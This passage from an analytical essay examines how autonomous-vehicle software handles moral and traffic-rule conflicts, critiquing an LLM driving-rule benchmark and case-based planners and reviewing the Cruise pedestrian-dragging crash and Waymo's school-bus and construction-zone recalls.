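| Rules in the question | Two rules | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 83.7% | 77.9% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| Rules about other road users | 72.1% | 69.8% | 64.9% | 59.2% |
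| Both kinds | 69.8% | 65.7% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Conflicting rules | 44.2% | 42.2% | 37.3% | 34.8% |

Ma and colleagues say that GPT-5 pro's accuracy drops by more than 20 points when the number of rules rises to four or five. In their figures, it drops that much only with five fixed rules.

Mistakes about single rules could also account for much of the decline, which isn't steep enough to suggest that combinations are a special obstacle. If a model got each rule right 86.9% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get all five right about half the time. GPT-5 pro did slightly better than that when the rules were compatible, though guessing among four answers helps.

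Conflicting rules are different, because the correct answer depends on a priority list. Pedestrian safety comes first, followed by making way for emergency vehicles, instructions from someone directing traffic, traffic lights, signs and road markings. Right of way, defensive driving and emergency exceptions come last. The test prompts printed in the paper don't include this list. A model that put defensive driving ahead of a road marking would be marked wrong, although many driving instructors might approve. The prompt for writing the questions also called for correct answers that were "counterintuitive but reasonable" and weren't always the safest option.

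The score of 44.2% therefore depends both on how well GPT-5 pro reasons about conflicts and on whether its ranking matches the testers'. Thirty human drivers got more than 98% right on a sample from each level. The paper doesn't report whether they had seen the list. If, like the models, they hadn't, most drivers seem to know the ranking already, and the models' failure is a real weakness.

The quality of the questions is also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them, and Claude, GPT-5 pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro each had to approve every one. All three then got fewer than half of the conflict questions right. They were given the answer and an explanation when they approved the questions, so accepting a justification may be easier for them than working out an answer, or they may have approved too readily. People checked only 5% of the approved questions. Even an example in the instructions for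 writing questions lists B as the correct answer while its explanation supports A.

Training on similar questions improved scores on conflicts. The best of the retrained models, Qwen3-VL 8B, went from 35.0% to 60.2%. Asking it to reason step by step and giving it extracts from the traffic rules had raised its score only to 40.9%, so most of the gain came from the training examples, whose answers follow the priority list. Because that nine-item list is already written down, it would be more direct to store it in a rule-based planner, which could apply it every time as long as its perception system recognised which rules were relevant.

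### Learning from worked cases

A designer can also give a language model a set of good decisions to imitate. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) drew ten values from 131 Confucian classics, including benevolence, moderation and propriety. They built a library of 135 motorway scenes. For each scene, a language model chose the relevant values, explained its reasoning and selected an action, and a researcher with a doctorate in Chinese philosophy corrected the results. During a drive, the program finds the three stored scenes most like the current one and gives them to the language model as examples.

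The program relies on cases instead of a complete set of rules, which resembles how Dancy and McDowell describe moral skill. In simulation, the car completed 30 decisions without a collision in 93% of runs on a four-lane road, 86% on a busier five-lane road, and 72% on a five-lane road with even more traffic. All the stored scenes came from the second setting, but they seem to have helped in conditions they didn't cover, because the best competing method reached only 47% on the busiest road. Even with the stored scenes, the car crashed in more than a quarter of its runs there.

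The scores count collisions, so they don't show whether the car drove with benevolence or propriety. The way the program chooses examples also limits what it can learn from them. It compares where the vehicles are now and where they will be in one second at their current speeds, so it would retrieve the same examples for a funeral procession as for an ordinary queue with the same spacing. To find morally similar examples, it would need a measure of moral similarity, and someone would have to define that measure or supply the data to learn it.

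### A learned planner with a written check

Learned planners can also break rules that everyone accepts. Many learn by imitating recorded drivers, who sometimes follow other cars too closely. Ma and colleagues tested two learned planners, UniAD and VAD, on scenes made from their traffic-rule questions. Each planner's overall driving score was about 40% lower than on a standard benchmark, though Ma and colleagues' test had only fifteen short routes.

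Engineers can limit such faults by adding a separate check on the planner's trajectories, as Waymo does. Mobileye's RSS formula suits this purpose because it can check a trajectory regardless of how the planner produced it. The designers then only have to write down what the car must never do, rather than how to drive well.

This is a much shorter list, but it still needs exceptions. Suppose a police officer waves a car through a red light. The learned planner may have been trained on many such cases and correctly propose to go, but a check that contains only the rule about red lights will reject the trajectory. Engineers could leave traffic lights out of the check, but then nothing stops the planner from running a red light by mistake. Or they could add an exception for officers, but the check would then probably need its own neural network to recognise them.

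The check also leaves many moral choices to the learned planner. A car behind a cyclist might be able to wait, pass with 1.5 metres of room at 50 km/h, or pass with 2.5 metres by moving closer to oncoming traffic. If all three trajectories satisfy the check, the planner's training determines how it divides delay and risk among the cyclist, the passengers and the oncoming driver. Engineers don't have to choose that division themselves and may not be able to say what it is.

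### Checking what a network has learned

A critic can object to a written weight before anyone is hurt, but engineers have to test a network to discover what standard it applies. If it makes no mistakes in *n* randomly chosen cases, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing that it goes wrong less than once in a million cases takes about three million cases without a mistake. This is manageable in simulation when a computer can recognise a mistake, such as a collision, but much harder when people have to agree on the right answer to each case. In both situations, the result applies only to roads that resemble those in the test.

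Engineers can also look inside the network. Goel and colleagues built theirs to be easy to study, and with about 104,000 parameters it is tiny by current standards. They traced its treatment of criminals mostly to the first of its two layers, and suggest that engineers could correct a bias there without retraining the whole network. They also searched part of the second layer for the neurons that produced its overall ranking of people. But removing the 45 neurons they found reduced the agreement between its choices and that ranking only from 92.1% to 90.8%, so most of what produced those choices was elsewhere in the network.

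People may want reasons as well as good results. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* cites a study in which people expected AI systems to justify moral decisions as fully as humans do. A network's designers could tell an injured cyclist how often the network had chosen well in tests, but that wouldn't explain why it had put her at risk.

A learned standard can still be made public. Noothigattu and colleagues' combined model is a list of 23 averaged weights, which a government could publish and voters could dispute. Voters could also dispute the corrections that Agrawal and colleagues made to their simple model. A legislature can accept or reject each correction only after someone has written it down. It might reject the exception for criminals as prejudice, but keep the one that holds adults more responsible than children for crossing illegally, as a reasonable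 view of fault.

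## Situations on the road that the designers had not settled

Engineers sometimes learn how a planner handles an unexpected situation only when a car encounters it in traffic. This happened when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and when Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses and into freeway construction zones. Neither company has published its full planner, so outsiders have to infer some of the causes from recall reports and investigations.

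### A pedestrian under the car

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a green light. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then pulled forward with her underneath, but she survived.

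Cruise (2024) published an outside investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together this sequence from the two documents:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing | 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 22 km/h |
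| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead | 30 km/h |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car sends commands to brake and steer | 31 km/h |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres | Up to 12 km/h |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

Exponent found no hardware or software breakdown, so the car seems to have behaved roughly as designed. But Stanford CIS (2024), a law-school research centre, points out that the published analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants.

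The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. A simple rule against speeding up while anyone is on the crossing ahead would have kept the car well short of her when the Nissan hit her. Koopman thinks the car may have broken California law, which requires drivers to slow down or take other action as necessary to protect people on crossings.

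Better prediction would also have helped. Almost two seconds before the Nissan and the woman collided, the software's forecasts for them were consistent with a collision, but the system didn't account for the possibility that they might hit each other. It then lost track of her for much of the time before the car itself hit her. According to Exponent, the car could still have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane.

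The dragging had a different cause. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software chose whether to pull over or stay still based on who was involved, which part of the car took the impact, and how severe the crash seemed. It wrongly classified this crash as a side impact and chose to pull over. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance news site, reports that an error about the car's position also contributed. The car was already in the lane nearest the kerb.

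Better perception could have prevented the dragging, since one of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout. A rule could also have required the car to stay still after hitting something that might be a person until a human had checked, which would have depended less on the sensors. The car had already braked because its software treated an unidentified object ahead as a possible person, and it only had to keep doing so after the impact. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car had started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

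A harm estimate would have helped only if it had allowed for the software being wrong about the crash. If the planner had assigned a 5% chance to someone being under the car, and a harm of 0.8 to moving in that case, the risk of moving would have been 0.04, far more than the risk of briefly blocking a lane on a city street at night. If the planner had treated the side impact as certain, it would have estimated the risk of moving as close to zero and pulled over anyway.

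Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers wanted cars to clear the road quickly because stranded robotaxis had drawn public criticism. If so, they balanced delay against danger but gave too little weight to the chance that the car had misunderstood the crash. Cruise's software update would have kept the car still in this case, though the recall report doesn't explain how.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and accused the company of not disclosing the dragging. Cruise had ceased operating by January 2025, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025), a summary by the US road safety regulator NHTSA.

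### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In Atlanta in September 2025, a Waymo came out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped bus and drove around it, near children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month.

Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. Some cars stopped correctly for a bus but then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, because their software calculated that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.

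The software had two sensible requirements, to stay stopped for a school bus and to keep out of its way, and it sometimes gave priority to the wrong one. A school bus can be a reason to move or a reason to stay, as holists about reasons would expect. But the pattern is simple, because drivers can tell which applies from the bus's lights and stop arm. Waymo responded by preventing the car from putting the second requirement ahead of the first.

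The software already had an instruction not to block priority vehicles. The problem began in August 2025, when a release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software then sometimes concluded that the car was blocking someone when the car was stopped for a bus. Engineers who reviewed only the driving rules could have missed this, because the release changed the predictions that determined when a rule applied.

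A planner designed to minimise harm might also have driven past the bus if its sensors showed no child nearby, because it would have estimated a very low risk. Waymo reported no collisions from this fault and said the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. The law requires drivers to wait even when they can't see a child, because the bus may block their view of one.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Austin's school district had recorded 19 illegal passes of school buses, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November about its software updates. Some cars didn't get the update until later that month, so those five passes don't prove that it failed.

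An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. According to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a page from the US transport accident investigator NTSB, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

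Unlike the Cruise car, this car took time to consult a remote worker, but the worker got the facts wrong. Changing which of the two requirements took priority couldn't have prevented this. Better recognition could have, as could a rule that remote workers may not overrule the car when the sensors detect flashing lights.

In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026.

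### Construction zones and a patrol car

Waymo's cars had entered freeway construction zones several times before California banned them from freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo concluded that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

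Suppose a truck has stopped in a car's lane, and the next lane is closed off with cones but looks empty. Driving between the cones reduces the risk of hitting the truck, but there may be workers 200 metres further on, beyond what the car can see. A planner that minimised harm would have to estimate how likely it was that workers were there. A rule against driving through cones, like the earlier one about railway crossings, already accounts for that danger.

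Waymo changed these priorities in June and improved the software's ability to recognise construction zones. It also made cars slow down when they might be in one. All the recalled cars had the update by 29 June.

Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026. A driverless Waymo also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic, according to Campbell's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The closure incident suggests that the June update didn't cover every kind of closure, though outsiders can't tell whether the cars failed to recognise this one or recognised it and prioritised something else.

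A self-driving car can usually overtake a slow vehicle if the next lane is empty, but it should stay behind a patrol car that is holding back traffic. As with the officer waving a car through a junction, a rule could cover this exception, while a harm estimate would have to allow for a danger out of sight. With either approach, the software would have to recognise what the patrol car was doing.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers passenger service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas of the country where it offered them. The ban and the pause were both in force on 18 November, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that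 the ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

### How far these failures support the sceptics

The sceptics argue that moral features combine in too many ways to settle in advance. The Cruise crash had some of these features, since the woman was crossing against the signal and the police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault. But neither fact affected whether the Cruise car should drive forward with her underneath. Similarly, nobody needed to weigh a child's life against an adult's to know that a car should wait for a school bus or keep out of a construction zone.

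The designers' difficulty was getting the software to recognise these situations and apply the right priorities. Such faults can also come from how parts of the software combine, as when a new prediction method made an old instruction about priority vehicles cause trouble. Designers can't test every such combination, so the episodes support a weaker, engineering version of the sceptics' argument.

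Repairing faults one at a time may also leave similar ones in place. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* describes a Waymo recall over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes another Waymo recall after a car encountered a flooded road. Most drivers would know what to do in both situations without a special rule.

A broad default can cover many cases that designers didn't list. "Stay still if someone may be under the car" works whatever the person's age and whoever caused the crash. But no single default works everywhere. Staying still would have been right for the Cruise car on a city street, while a car that stops in a live freeway lane may cause another crash. Designers still have to sort situations into types, though far fewer than the ten million descriptions in the earlier example.

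### What a low crash rate can show

These failures come from companies whose cars have driven millions of miles, mostly without serious trouble. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports Waymo's analysis of 271 million driverless miles. According to that analysis, its cars were in 841 (82%) fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026.

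An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

These results are strong evidence that a car can drive more safely than people without having an answer for every situation. If unforeseen situations were common and Waymo's cars usually handled them disastrously, the injury rate would be much higher. The results don't show whether the safety comes from rules or harm estimates, because Waymo combines a learned planner with written checks and also uses remote workers.

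A fleet can also have a low overall crash rate and still have a serious fault in a rare situation. Cruise estimated that its post-collision fault could lead to a crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be about 3 to 27 such crashes over 271 million miles. Adding 27 injury crashes to Waymo's total would still leave a reduction of 79%.

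Rare faults are also hard to find before they hurt someone. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles in total when the woman was injured. If a fault causes a crash once every 10 million miles on average, a fleet has about a 60% chance of driving five million miles without such a crash.

Even a perfect record in a rare situation is weak evidence that the cars handle it reliably. If a situation comes up once every 10 million miles, Waymo's cars have met it about 27 times. If they had handled it correctly every time, the 3/<i>n</i> rule from the previous section would show only that they fail in fewer than about 11% of such cases.

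Miles driven with old software may also be poor evidence of how a new release will drive. The school-bus fault came from an update that Waymo deployed widely in September 2025 and began correcting in November. A fault in shared software can also affect many cars at once, whereas one person's driving mistake doesn't make other drivers more likely to repeat it. On one day in May, seven Waymos drove into construction zones.

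Injury statistics don't count dangerous driving that hurts nobody. Waymo identified 12 citations related to its school-bus fault but no collisions, so the fault added nothing to its injury rate. Regulators would learn more from how many times its cars met a stopped school bus and how often they illegally passed it, as a share of those encounters, compared with human drivers.
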